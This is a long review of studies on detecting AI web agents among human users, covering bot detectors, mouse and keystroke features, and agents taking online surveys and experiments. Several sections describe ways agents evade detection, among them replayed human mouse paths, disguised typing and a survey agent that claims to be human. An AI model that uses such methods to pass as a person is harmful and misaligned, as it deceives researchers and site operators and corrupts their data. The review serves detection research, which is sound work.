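Website operators care more about which agents their own systems let through than about puzzles in a laboratory. Ousat and colleagues also gave agents in their standard form 20 attempts to log in to each test site. The only agent that consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3 ran as an extension in a person's ordinary browser. Several agents passed Turnstile. One agent, Comet, refused to try because it treated the request as an attempt to get around a login.

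Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five deployed systems, including the company's own product, Proof of Human. Two of the company's founders wrote the paper, so they had a commercial interest in the other four doing badly. The benchmark ran 150 automated sessions against each system, ten for each combination of five tasks and three types of bot, including AI agents.

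The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the bots. Proof of Human caught the most, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, while Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro caught the fewest. These rates combine all three types of bot, so they don't show how many of the AI agents each system caught. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did get past reCAPTCHA v3. Ousat and colleagues, who don't sell a detector, also found Turnstile easier for agents to pass than reCAPTCHA v3, but they didn't test Proof of Human. Roundtable acknowledges that nobody in its test was trying hard to evade the systems, and that it didn't measure how often the systems flagged real people.

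Another vendor's figures have the same weakness. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports a test by Resemble AI in which six existing tools caught very few disguised agents and the company's own product caught at least 98.8%. Resemble AI did not give the number of sessions or how often the tools wrongly flagged people. Without the second figure, the test can't show how well the product tells people from agents, because a tool that flagged every visitor would also catch every agent.

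Roundtable says that analysing behaviour explains the better results in its comparison of five products. It says agents click with perfect precision and react at unnaturally regular intervals, which systems that check only the device don't detect. The comparison can't show whether this explanation is right, because the products differ in many other ways. To find out how much behaviour contributes, researchers have to test detectors that use only mouse movements and typing.

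## Do mouse movements and typing separate people from agents?

In experiments with unmodified agents, detectors that use only mouse movements, typing and scrolling have told people from agents almost without error. But much of this success comes from how the agents' software passes clicks and text to the browser, and much less from the small irregularities of human movement that popular explanations of CAPTCHAs describe.

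### What a browser records

A script on a web page can log events, such as a pointer movement, the press or release of a key or mouse button, a scroll, or a change to a text field. The script stores the time of each event along with details such as the pointer's position. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) timed events to about a millisecond and kept at most one pointer position every 16 milliseconds, about how often a typical screen refreshes. At that rate, a half-second pointer movement to a button produces about 30 positions.

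People rarely move the pointer in a straight line. They start in slightly the wrong direction, overshoot or stop short, and then correct the movement. They also hold keys and mouse buttons for varying lengths of time. To compare sessions, researchers reduce records of this activity to features, numbers that each summarise one aspect of a session.

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance between the start and end of a movement, divided by the distance the pointer travelled. Suppose a button is 600 pixels to the right. Halfway there the pointer is 125 pixels off the straight line, and it then reaches the button, overshoots by 30 pixels and comes back. If it moves straight between these points, it travels

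√(300² + 125²) + √(300² + 125²) + 30 + 30 = 325 + 325 + 60 = 710 pixels,

so the path efficiency is 600/710, or about 0.85. A program that moves the pointer in a straight line scores 1.

Another feature is the standard deviation of click lengths, or how far they typically are from their average. If someone's three clicks last 80, 110 and 140 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 30 milliseconds, which is typical for people. If a program's clicks last 1, 1 and 2 milliseconds, the standard deviation is about 0.6 milliseconds.

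The movement rate is the number of pointer movements the browser reports, divided by the length of the session. If a person moves the mouse for 15 seconds of a one-minute session, and the browser reports 60 movements a second during that time, the rate is 15 per second. An agent that clicks 12 times in a one-minute session, with one reported movement per click, has a rate of 0.2 per second.

Human movement also has regularities that a detector can check. According to Fitts's law, people take longer to reach targets that are further away or smaller. Choudhary and colleagues used this version of it to time artificial movements:

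time in milliseconds = 50 + 150 × log₂(distance/width + 1).

A person should take about 350 milliseconds to move the mouse to a button 100 pixels wide from 300 pixels away, and about 500 milliseconds from 700 pixels away. An agent can therefore move the mouse along a path as irregular as a person's and still cover the distance too quickly.

### Agents as sold

Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times on a dummy website, where the agents booked flights, bought keyboards and replied in a forum. The 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The researchers then used a classifier to identify whether a person or one of the seven agents had produced each session.

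The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.9994 using 50 features of mouse movement, typing and scrolling. The F1 score combines the share of each group's sessions that the classifier identifies with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using only browser details, such as fonts and screen size, because some agents running on the same computer had identical browsers.

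None of the seven agents moved the pointer continuously. For each click, the browser reported a single movement directly to the target, then the press and release of the button. Because the pointer traced no path, the site didn't need to compare curves to tell the agents from people.

The agents' typing was almost as easy to recognise. The table shows the average times for people and for the four agents that at least sometimes typed ordinary text key by key. The gap is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

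| | Gap between keys (ms) | Standard deviation of the gap (ms) | Time each key is held (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 120.4 | 78.7 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 0.8 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 0.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At these speeds, a person takes about 22 seconds to type 100 characters, Manus about five seconds and Claude less than a fifth of a second. People also often press the next key before releasing the last one. Wang and colleagues noticed this overlap but did not need to use it as a feature, because the timing differences were already so large.

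The other three agents (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, and Perplexity's Comet) pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. In the forum task, the instructions told every agent to type its reply, not paste it. Only Claude changed its method in response, from filling in the whole field at once to pressing keys, but it pressed them far faster than any person could.

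Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people did, but for different reasons. Manus pressed it before it began to fill in a field, perhaps to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another version with the same meaning. Counting deletions alone would not have distinguished these habits from people correcting mistakes. A detector would also need to use when the deletions happen and what follows them.

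Some of the measured times depend on the browser as much as on the agent. Browser Use's code specifies a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and a hold of 1 millisecond, but the site measured a gap of 5.3 milliseconds and a hold of 10.2. Wang and colleagues think the browser saved up the key presses and processed them in bursts. If so, a browser update could change an agent's measured typing pattern even if the agent stayed the same.

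The classifier was much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Mistaking one agent for another also counts as an error, so these scores don't show how often the classifier confused agents with people. Adding the browser details brought the score back up to at least 0.93, but partly because the agents ran on the same few machines in training and testing.

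Detectors also need time to collect enough behaviour. In the original test, accuracy levelled off after about three minutes of behaviour, or one minute with browser details included, and many visits are shorter than that. This is one reason to keep scoring a visitor throughout the session, as Cloudflare's newest system does, according to its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*.

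### Agents that do move the mouse

In a similar experiment, Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on a website of seven short pages and had 30 people visit the same pages. Their classifier used 108 behavioural features and identified every session correctly, both when telling people from agents and when naming the agent.

Several of these agents moved the pointer between clicks and typed key by key, unlike the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They included agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had jumped straight to their targets there. A site that identified agents by their lack of pointer movement would therefore have missed some that were available within weeks of that experiment, even though nobody had tried to disguise them.

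But the perfect score may have little to do with how people move. Kang and colleagues had designed the pages to bring out differences between agents. For example, one page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and just two of the six agents clicked it. Four agents never reached the last page in any of their 30 runs. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, and that alone could have separated those four agents from people who completed the whole series. An ordinary website has no fixed series of pages that every human visitor completes.

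The human sample was also small and uniform. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, which protected their privacy, but the data therefore contained no variation in mice, trackpads or screens. And 30 people are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of people would still have a 21% chance of flagging none of the 30.

Some people's ordinary habits resemble the behavior that exposed the agents. Password managers fill in text fields without any key presses. People who navigate with the keyboard, including many blind people who use screen readers, may never move a pointer, and phones don't have one. The studies by Wang and colleagues, of students, and by Kang and colleagues, of volunteers, don't show how often a detector would flag such visitors. A site would have to treat a lack of pointer movement as normal for some of them, which would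 give agents a way to avoid the check.

### Replaying human movements

The agents in both experiments did not try to hide. Choudhary and colleagues tested what happens when agents do try, using sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright.

Three of the four human-or-bot detectors classified roughly a third of these sessions as human, even without any disguise. The detectors were trained on simulated bots. About a third of those bots produced no mouse, scroll or keyboard events, and another third moved in nearly straight lines with very short clicks. Claude's sessions resembled neither these bots nor people. The two detectors that missed the most agents gave Claude's sessions an average bot probability of 63%, not far above the 50% threshold for calling a session automated.

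Choudhary and colleagues write that this failure does not depend on how they simulated the bots. That is hard to accept, because a detector trained on other bots would have learned a different boundary between bots and people.

They then added a third category, "agent", and trained three types of classifier on examples of all three groups. They repeated this with ten random selections of the data, and the classifiers caught every agent in all 30 runs. The improvement came from including agents in the training data. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that a detector with two categories would also catch agents if it were trained on examples of them labelled as bots. The separate category lets a site treat agents differently from other bots. All the agent examples came from one model and one browser-control program, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers would recognise a different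 agent.

The disguises became more elaborate. The simplest used hand-written rules to produce curved paths and random pauses. Next, the researchers trained a program on 14,342 segments of human mouse movement to generate new paths, and later added jitter and more human timing to its output. In the last disguise, which covered 524 sessions, the agent replayed recorded human movements. For each movement, a program found a recording of similar length and direction, then scaled and rotated it to end at the right place. The researchers also removed the pauses in which an agent normally waits for its language model.

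The classifiers still detected every session. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the raw mouse events that Playwright leaves out, since the replay changed the pointer's path but not how the software delivered clicks and scrolling.

One of their features shows how much depended on missing data. It measures the share of clicks that come right after a sudden jump of the pointer. The researchers had expected this share to be high for agents, but it was zero in every undisguised session because the software reported too little movement for a jump to appear in the record. People's pointers do occasionally jump, and their share averaged about 5%. The classifiers could therefore use the absence of jumps as a sign of an agent.

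To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced detection least. They still caught every agent with only two of the 17 features left, the movement rate and the standard deviation of click lengths. Path efficiency and the variety of movement directions, which describe the shape of human movement, were among the first four features they removed.

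Features meant to capture the agent's reasoning were also unnecessary. Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to alternate between long pauses, while the model generates its next step, and quick bursts of action. They built four features to detect this rhythm, but all four were gone by the tenth removal. They conclude that their detector recognises automation software rather than the model's reasoning. It doesn't depend much on fine details of human movement either, since using recorded human hand movements didn't help the agent avoid detection.

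### Different tasks and different recorders

In Choudhary and colleagues' data, the people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, logged in, read articles and scrolled. None of the people typed anything, so a classifier could have done well by labelling every session that included typing as an agent's.

The researchers checked for this by removing every feature related to typing, scrolling or the pauses between actions. With the nine features that remained, all measurable in both sets of tasks, the classifiers still caught every agent at every level of disguise. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which the classifiers only detect whether a keyboard was used.

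But the tasks could also affect the remaining features. Solving a visual CAPTCHA requires a lot of pointer movement in a short time, while someone reading an article may not touch the mouse for a minute. If people had done the agents' tasks, their movement rates would probably have been lower and closer to those of the agents. Even in the existing data, when the movement rate was the only feature left, the classifier missed 30% of the undisguised agents because it could not separate them from the people who moved the pointer least.

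The human and agent data were also recorded differently. The human data came from a public collection that, by default, stores the pointer's position and button state 240 times a second. Choudhary and colleagues inferred from this when each click began and ended. For the agents, they recorded browser events directly. The two features that mattered most, movement rate and click length, could both change with the recording method. The researchers converted the human paths to a common rate of 60 positions a second, but this doesn't make the two sources equivalent.

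This weakness matters little for undisguised agents, because Wang's and Kang's groups also found large differences when they used the same tasks and recording script for people and agents. It matters more for the replayed movements, which neither group tested. The lack of natural mouse reports before a click plausibly explains the perfect score, but a difference between the recorders could have contributed. To separate these two effects, somebody would have to record people doing the agents' tasks with the agents' recorder, then replay those recordings. Choudhary and colleagues recommend collecting human data on matching tasks.

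### When the software changes

Traces of automation software can identify agents only as long as agents use that software. Playwright controls the browser through a channel that several similar programs also use. Choudhary and colleagues expect those programs to leave the same traces, but they know of no measurements that confirm it. They do not expect the traces from agents that send input through the operating system, as a real mouse and keyboard do. According to the paper, Anthropic's Computer Use already works this way on Macs, so such agents may visit a site even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

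Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, measured how a change in software affects a related problem, that of identifying which language model runs a visitor already known to be an agent. Fourteen models did research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, all through the same browser-control software. A classifier used the type and timing of their actions to identify most models with an F1 score above 70%, and the highest score was 96%. Guessing would have scored about 7%.

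When the researchers switched to a different control program, the classifier did little better than guessing. Training it on sessions from both programs brought the average score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Adding random delays between actions also cut accuracy sharply, but training on delayed sessions restored most of it, because the classifier then relied less on timing and more on features such as where the model clicked.

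These results are about telling models apart, so they don't give an accuracy for telling agents from people. They show that a language model's choices leave a recognisable pattern when the software stays the same, a pattern Choudhary and colleagues' detector never needed to use. They also suggest that a defender can recover from a change in software, but only after collecting sessions from the changed agent. A site can collect these for a commercial product by running it on its own pages, but not for an agent that an attacker has modified in private.

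Recognising an unfamiliar agent without such sessions is harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier flagged it as unknown. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models, but one model scored between 0.38 and 0.47, worse than guessing, on three of the four sets of tasks. That model was also the easiest to identify when the classifier had seen it before, so good results on known agents are weak evidence that a classifier will detect new ones.

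Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that published detectors classified their agent's sessions as human. They caution that passing a detector does not make behaviour human-like, and the timing between the agent's actions still differed from people's.

If an agent's clicks and key presses reach the browser just as a person's do, a detector has to rely on the variation in human behavior. Kang and colleagues argue that this variation would be fairly hard to imitate, because an agent would need human-like pauses, exploration and reactions to the page as well as realistic mouse paths. They did not test this, and they accept that their method could not identify an agent that imitated people perfectly.

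Replayed movements may still leave some evidence, because the program has to fit them to a page they weren't recorded on. Suppose it stretches a 300-pixel movement to cover 700 pixels and keeps the original timing. By the version of Fitts's law above, the movement would take 350 milliseconds, while a person would need about 500. The error shrinks if the program has a recording of nearly the right length, and people's own times vary too, so one movement would rarely be enough to identify a program. Choudhary and colleagues' experiment can't show how much evidence a whole session of such movements would provide, because their classifiers could catch every session without that evidence.

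## What happens when agents take surveys and experiments meant for people?

Researchers recruit many participants through websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people small sums to answer questions or press keys. Someone who has an agent do the work still gets paid if the agent passes for a person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe people who do this as participants trying to earn a few dollars. Online research is a good field test for telling agents from people, because participants who use agents have a reason to make them look human, and researchers study the results closely.

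### A respondent that passes the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes surveys as an invented person. It received a random age, education, income and home state for each survey, and it remembered its earlier answers. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best models.

Surveys often include attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood gave the agent 20 of them, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in these 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. (The figure of 43,000 that sometimes appears beside this rate is close to the 43,800 evaluations in the whole paper, most of which were not attention checks.)

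Each of the 20 questions tests whether the respondent follows instructions, understands a text, reasons correctly or promises to pay attention. A program can do all of this without resembling a person in any other way.

Some of Westwood's other tests did check for human limits. The agent declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for language models but that most people can't do, such as reciting the US Constitution. When asked for the 50 state capitals, it got 30% right when playing someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree. Westwood concedes that the agent's overall score of 74.8% was too high for a typical person. The agent also misspelled words over three times as often in the least educated role as in the role of a college graduate.

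The agent also imitated physical behaviour. It waited as long as a person might need to read each question, moved the mouse in a human-like way, and typed its answers key by key, with errors and corrections. None of the 20 attention checks measures this behaviour, so the 99.8% result doesn't show whether the imitation would fool a detector that does.

The answers also varied less than people's would. None of the invented people under 30 owned a home, and none of those over 65 spent any time at children's sporting events. On a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, the agreement between related answers was 0.99 out of a possible 1, and real people are rarely that consistent. Westwood wanted each survey to look reasonable by itself and did not try to reproduce a population. A researcher would struggle to notice such patterns if only a few agents were hidden among many people. Westwood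 calculated that 10 to 52 agents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls of about 1,600 respondents each before the 2024 US election.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than joining a survey platform, building up a credible account and taking surveys repeatedly without detection. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do the harder task. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. The objection is still fair, because a platform can compare an account's behaviour across many surveys.

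Leib Litman, a co-founder of the competing platform CloudResearch, goes further in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He says that no agent yet moves the mouse, clicks and times its answers like a person, and that his company can identify agents with nearly 100% accuracy. Westwood designed an agent to imitate this behaviour. Running CloudResearch's detector on it would do much to settle the matter, but Westwood has not released the code, as Rothschild and colleagues complain.

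### Agents that refuse or own up

Commercial agents are less likely to pose as people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity 270 times on a survey about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). One version of the survey asked participants not to use AI, and another blocked copying and pasting.

Google's Gemini refused to take the survey in all 90 runs because the consent form called for real human answers. Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version seven times, but each time it chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI.

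Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. On the ordinary survey, Perplexity's agent completed two of ten runs with that instruction, compared with all ten after a plain request. Claude's total fell from five to three. The survey also asked whether AI had helped fill it in, and the agents answered yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

For now, asking whether a respondent is an AI is a surprisingly good way to detect an off-the-shelf agent. But this depends on how companies train their models, and a participant can choose another model or write more careful instructions. Westwood asked his agent to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, and it typed 17 every time.

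The agents also differed in how they entered text. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck when the survey blocked pasting. Claude imitated human typing and got past the block, but the survey recorded no keyboard events while the text appeared. This clue, like the mouse and keyboard features that identified agents in other experiments, came from the software and had little to do with human irregularity.

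Xu and Malkin had run the survey with 250 paid participants in the summer of 2025, before such agents were widely available. They suspected anyone who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI of using a chatbot. In the basic survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, but they had no independent way to check.

Even a perfect test of human movement would pass these participants, because a person was moving the mouse, although a language model had written their answers. They made about as many mouse clicks as everyone else, 72 on average compared with 69.

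The suspected AI users stood out more in their written answers. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. Language models seem to pick certain dinner guests unusually often, as they do with certain numbers.

### Small models and hidden labels

Even agents running on small models can pass attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small downloadable models 600 times on a survey they had built. The models passed the attention checks in every completed run.

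One of these checks required choosing the right picture. The models could not see pictures, so they used the file names and written descriptions in the page's code. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy dropped towards the 50% expected from guessing. But a small model that also received screenshots still did well.

Removing the descriptions could keep out blind participants, whose screen readers rely on them, while still letting in a model that can process images. The experiment tested only attention and comprehension, and did not require the models to be inconsistent, slow or forgetful in the way people are.

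### Answers that are too even

A survey with several written answers gives researchers more to compare. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) used three surveys from 2017 to 2019, before people could use modern chatbots to answer for them. A language model read each person's answers and described their writing style, mood and effort. An agent then filled in the survey as that person.

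Existing programs for detecting AI-written text check one answer at a time, and the best of them averaged an AUC of only 0.61 against these agents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie instead looked at four properties of a respondent's whole set of answers: the number of questions answered, the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths varied, and how closely the answers stuck to the questions. Comparing these properties with those of five surveys known to come from people raised the average AUC to 0.75.

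The study measured variation in answer length by dividing the standard deviation by the average. For example, a person who writes answers of 2, 8, 10 and 20 words has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 6.5, which gives a score of 0.65. An agent that writes answers of 6, 8, 12 and 14 words has the same average but a score of 0.32. These are close to the typical scores in the survey of PhD students, which were 0.67 for people and 0.33 for agents. People also left more questions blank. In a survey on mental health at work, they typically answered two of the ten written questions, while the agents answered all ten.

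This kind of human variability is measurable without recording mouse movements, but it is also fairly easy to imitate. When the researchers told the agents to skip some questions and keep their answers short, the average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.66, and in one survey to 0.56. They did not test an attacker who set out to defeat all four measures.

Even the average result is too weak to justify excluding individual participants. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, the method catches 28% of agents. If agents filled in 50 of 1,000 surveys, it would flag about 14 agents and 48 people. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie recommend that a researcher review flagged surveys before rejecting anyone.

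### Response times

Experiments that time people's reactions looked safer than surveys, because an agent would have to reproduce differences of a few milliseconds. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, questioned this after examining data from 39 Prolific participants. Each had done a Posner cueing task, in which people respond to a target after a cue suggests where it will appear.

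People's response times usually form a lopsided distribution, with a long tail of slow responses, and successive times tend to be related. Van der Stigchel and colleagues simulated a simple bot that drew each response time independently from a bell curve. Several participants' times looked more like the simulated bot's than like people's, and the researchers suspected these participants were bots.

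Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with response times from a similar offline experiment and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. People can have unusual response times too. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for one particular task would cost more than it could earn.

Van der Stigchel's group accepted that their measures could not show that any participant was a bot. But in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), they presented videos of bots completing three standard tasks. They had created these bots just by giving instructions to an AI. This weakens Chetverikov's argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the original experiment included any bots.

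*CogArena*, a benchmark by Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), overstates the Posner letter's findings when it cites the letter as early evidence that agents can reproduce the shape of human response-time distributions. The letter showed only that some participants' response times resembled a simple simulation, and nobody has shown that those participants were agents.

Fernandez and colleagues' own results are more informative. Four inexpensive models did ten psychology experiments through a browser, ten times each. The researchers checked for 39 signatures, patterns that people reliably show in these experiments. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed all the checks for completing the experiment, usually because the agent declared itself finished too early. (A program that pressed random keys finished every time.)

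In sessions with enough data, agents reproduced some signatures almost always and others never:

| Signature | Sessions in which agents showed it |
|---|---|
| Preferring to save more people in moral dilemmas | 100% |
| Cooperating after the other player cooperated | 100% |
| Telling fraudulent emails from real ones | 90% |
| Recognising pictures seen earlier | 0 of 25 |
| Staying longer at a food source when travel is costly | 0 of 32 |
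| Responding faster when moving dots are easier to read | 0 of 21 |

The failure with moving dots probably says more about the software than the models, because the agents saw single screenshots, which don't show motion.

Fernandez and colleagues distinguish capacities, which anyone doing the task well would show, from biases and preferences, which good performance doesn't require. Agents reproduced biases in 66% of testable cases and capacities in 31%, though one might expect biases to be harder to copy. However, only six of the 39 signatures were biases, and four of those came from the same set of moral dilemmas.

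The agents' timing was much less human. They took up to about ten times as long as people, mostly because they had to wait for the model before each response. The researchers had switched off the time limits so that the agents could finish. Seven signatures concerned relative speed, such as getting faster with practice, and agents showed them in 30 of 217 testable cases.

These results may understate what a better agent can do. One stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher on the signatures overall, though it did each experiment only once. Nobody has yet run human participants through these versions of the experiments, so we don't know how many people would fail a test based on these signatures. Some might fail because a pattern that is clear in a group's average may be too faint to detect in one person's session.

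An agent can avoid being slow by writing a program to respond in its place. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues asked an agent to do a reading experiment as a person would, and let it automate its own behaviour. Participants read a sentence one word at a time, choosing at each step which of two words could come next. The agent's average speed and accuracy closely matched people's.

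The agent matched people less well on the finer effects of reading. People slow down at the end of a sentence, and the agent slowed down more. But it didn't slow down at a point in complicated sentences where people do. A classifier trained on people and agents, combined with one trained only on people, identified every agent and flagged no people. When Link and colleagues then told the agent to imitate people on all the measures they had used, the classifiers still caught 90% of the agent sessions and again flagged no people.

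This is some of the best evidence that human irregularities can still distinguish people from agents that deliberately try to copy them. But the researchers only gave the agent instructions and did not train it on human reading data. The detector also needed examples of agents. The classifier trained only on people caught every agent too, but nearly two-thirds of those it flagged were human.

### People mistaken for bots

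It is uncertain how many agents already take surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that 2.4% of people failed in person. On seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower rates among 5,200 participants on ten platforms. Agents made up 11% to 16% of participants on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere, and even these looked more like old-fashioned bots than agents running on language models.

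The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the gap. People at home might also fail more often than people in a room with a researcher, because they are distracted or ask a chatbot for help. If so, some of the failures Zhang and colleagues counted would come from people.

Prolific tested its own detector, which flagged all 125 surveys completed by five agents and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But 124 people are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 2%. At that rate, most flags would be wrong on a platform where at most 1% of participants are agents.

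Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, the psychologists Margaret Webb and June Tangney judged only 2.6% of an MTurk sample to be valid and blamed bots for the rest. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that this share is unusually low and that researchers are responsible for checking their data. Sulik points out that Webb and Tangney counted unfinished surveys and treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots, although people often fail these checks too.

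Litman's team investigated MTurk accounts with a history of bad answers. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in India. The account holders gave the Indian name in 96% of cases. The team also invited suspicious participants to video interviews and found real people, many of whom spoke little English and took surveys for the money. Litman's company sells access to more carefully checked participants, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the video interviews are strong evidence.

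A test that treats odd behaviour as a sign of a machine will therefore flag many people who are bored, careless or answering in a language they barely know. Researchers can reasonably exclude these people's answers, which may well be worthless for the study, but a website that used the same test to decide who is human would turn away human visitors.

Failing an attention check may now suggest that a respondent is a person rather than an AI agent. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 9% of the people not suspected of using AI failed a comprehension question, whereas Westwood's agent failed 0.17% of its checks. The questions were different, but if those rates applied to the same question, a person would be over fifty times as likely as the agent to answer wrongly. A researcher who excluded everyone who failed would remove some people and keep nearly all the agents. Mistakes wouldn't prove that a respondent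 was a person, either, because an operator can tell an agent to make a few.

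## Are human errors and strategies harder to imitate than human answers?

Agents now pass attention checks more reliably than people, but these checks record only whether an answer is correct. Process features also capture how someone reached the answer. In May 2026, Rmus and colleagues used such features to tell people from agents, then trained language models to imitate the human patterns. Their study therefore also tests whether the difference remains after this training.

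### What process features measure

One visitor might solve an image CAPTCHA row by row, while another jumps around the grid and selects a few tiles too many. Rmus and colleagues compared AI agents with people on two types of image CAPTCHA, a grid of separate pictures and a single picture cut into tiles. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved these about as well as people did, but the agents differed from people in the order of their clicks, how often the clicks changed direction, and how many extra tiles they selected.

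The Iowa Gambling Task offers more to measure. The player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Decks A and B pay well at first but bring larger losses, while C and D pay less and are safer. Here is an invented game of ten picks, with + for a gain and − for a loss:

A+ A− C+ C+ D− C+ C+ D+ D− C+

The player chose a safe deck in three of the first five picks and all of the last five, which suggests learning. They stayed with the same deck after four of six gains and switched after every loss. Someone who picked A and B once each and then alternated between C and D would also choose safe decks eight times out of ten, and might win as much money, but would never pick the same deck twice in a row. The money is the result, and the rates of staying, switching and learning are process features.

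Other researchers have found the same kind of difference in this game. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most language models won more than people. Both came to prefer the safe decks, C and D, but in the last ten rounds only people divided their picks about equally between the two. Most of the models also reacted more strongly to losses.

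### Thirty tasks of under a minute

Rmus and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept the results of 97, after dropping those with technical problems. Each of the three agents did the full set of tasks 50 times. The tasks were the CAPTCHA and 29 standard psychology tasks, such as recalling digits, searching for a red circle among distractors, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. No task had more than ten rounds or took longer than a minute. A program generated new material every time, so an agent could not memorise the answers.

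The researchers calculated 129 process features and trained a separate classifier for each task. On the 13 of 30 tasks where the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly, the average AUC was 0.88 for process features and 0.55 for scores alone.

The 0.55 is less informative than it looks, because the way the researchers selected the 13 tasks nearly guaranteed a low AUC for the scores. They used a statistical test that checks whether one group tends to score higher than the other, which is almost the same thing the AUC measures. This selection did not guarantee the 0.88, which was about as high as the 0.87 on the other 17 tasks.

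Some of the process features are scores on part of a task, such as how often someone recalls the first items in a list correctly. A person and an agent can make the same number of mistakes in different places, and the classifier detects where they occur. That difference is still useful to a website, but "process" here covers errors as well as strategies.

A site could combine several tasks to reduce its errors. If the scores form bell curves of equal width and the tasks provide independent evidence, four tasks with an AUC of 0.88 each are enough to catch 95% of agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. Those four tasks would take a visitor up to four minutes. Rmus and colleagues found that features from different tasks were mostly weakly correlated, so independence is a fair approximation.

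### Different instructions for people and agents

Part of the gap may be due to people and agents receiving different instructions. In the information sampling task, the player turns over numbered tiles in two rows of five and then says which row has the higher average. The instructions told people that they would lose points for every tile they turned over and that they should keep this penalty low. The prompt for agents didn't mention a penalty, although the screenshot may have shown one. The number of tiles turned over was one of the process features, so any difference in it could be due to the instructions.

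The working memory task was also different for agents. People briefly saw coloured squares and then had to remember where one had been. The agents' prompt referred to both the picture of the squares and the later question, so an agent could look up the answer. In a task about choosing between money now and money later, the researchers told people that there were no right or wrong answers, but told agents to reason about the trade-off.

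A website would show everyone the same text, so it could not rely on differences caused by the instructions, but it could benefit from those caused by how agents see a page. Like the agents in *CogArena*, these agents worked from single screenshots and had trouble with moving images. Rmus and colleagues expect that weakness to shrink as models learn to process video.

None of the prompts printed in the paper includes an instruction to behave like a person, so the 0.88 is a result for agents that weren't trying to pass as human. Such instructions alone might not have helped much, since the classifiers in Link and colleagues' reading experiment still detected 90% of sessions by an agent that tried to imitate people. But an attacker would surely try them. The three agents were also 2025 models that their makers have since replaced.

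### A model trained on ten million choices

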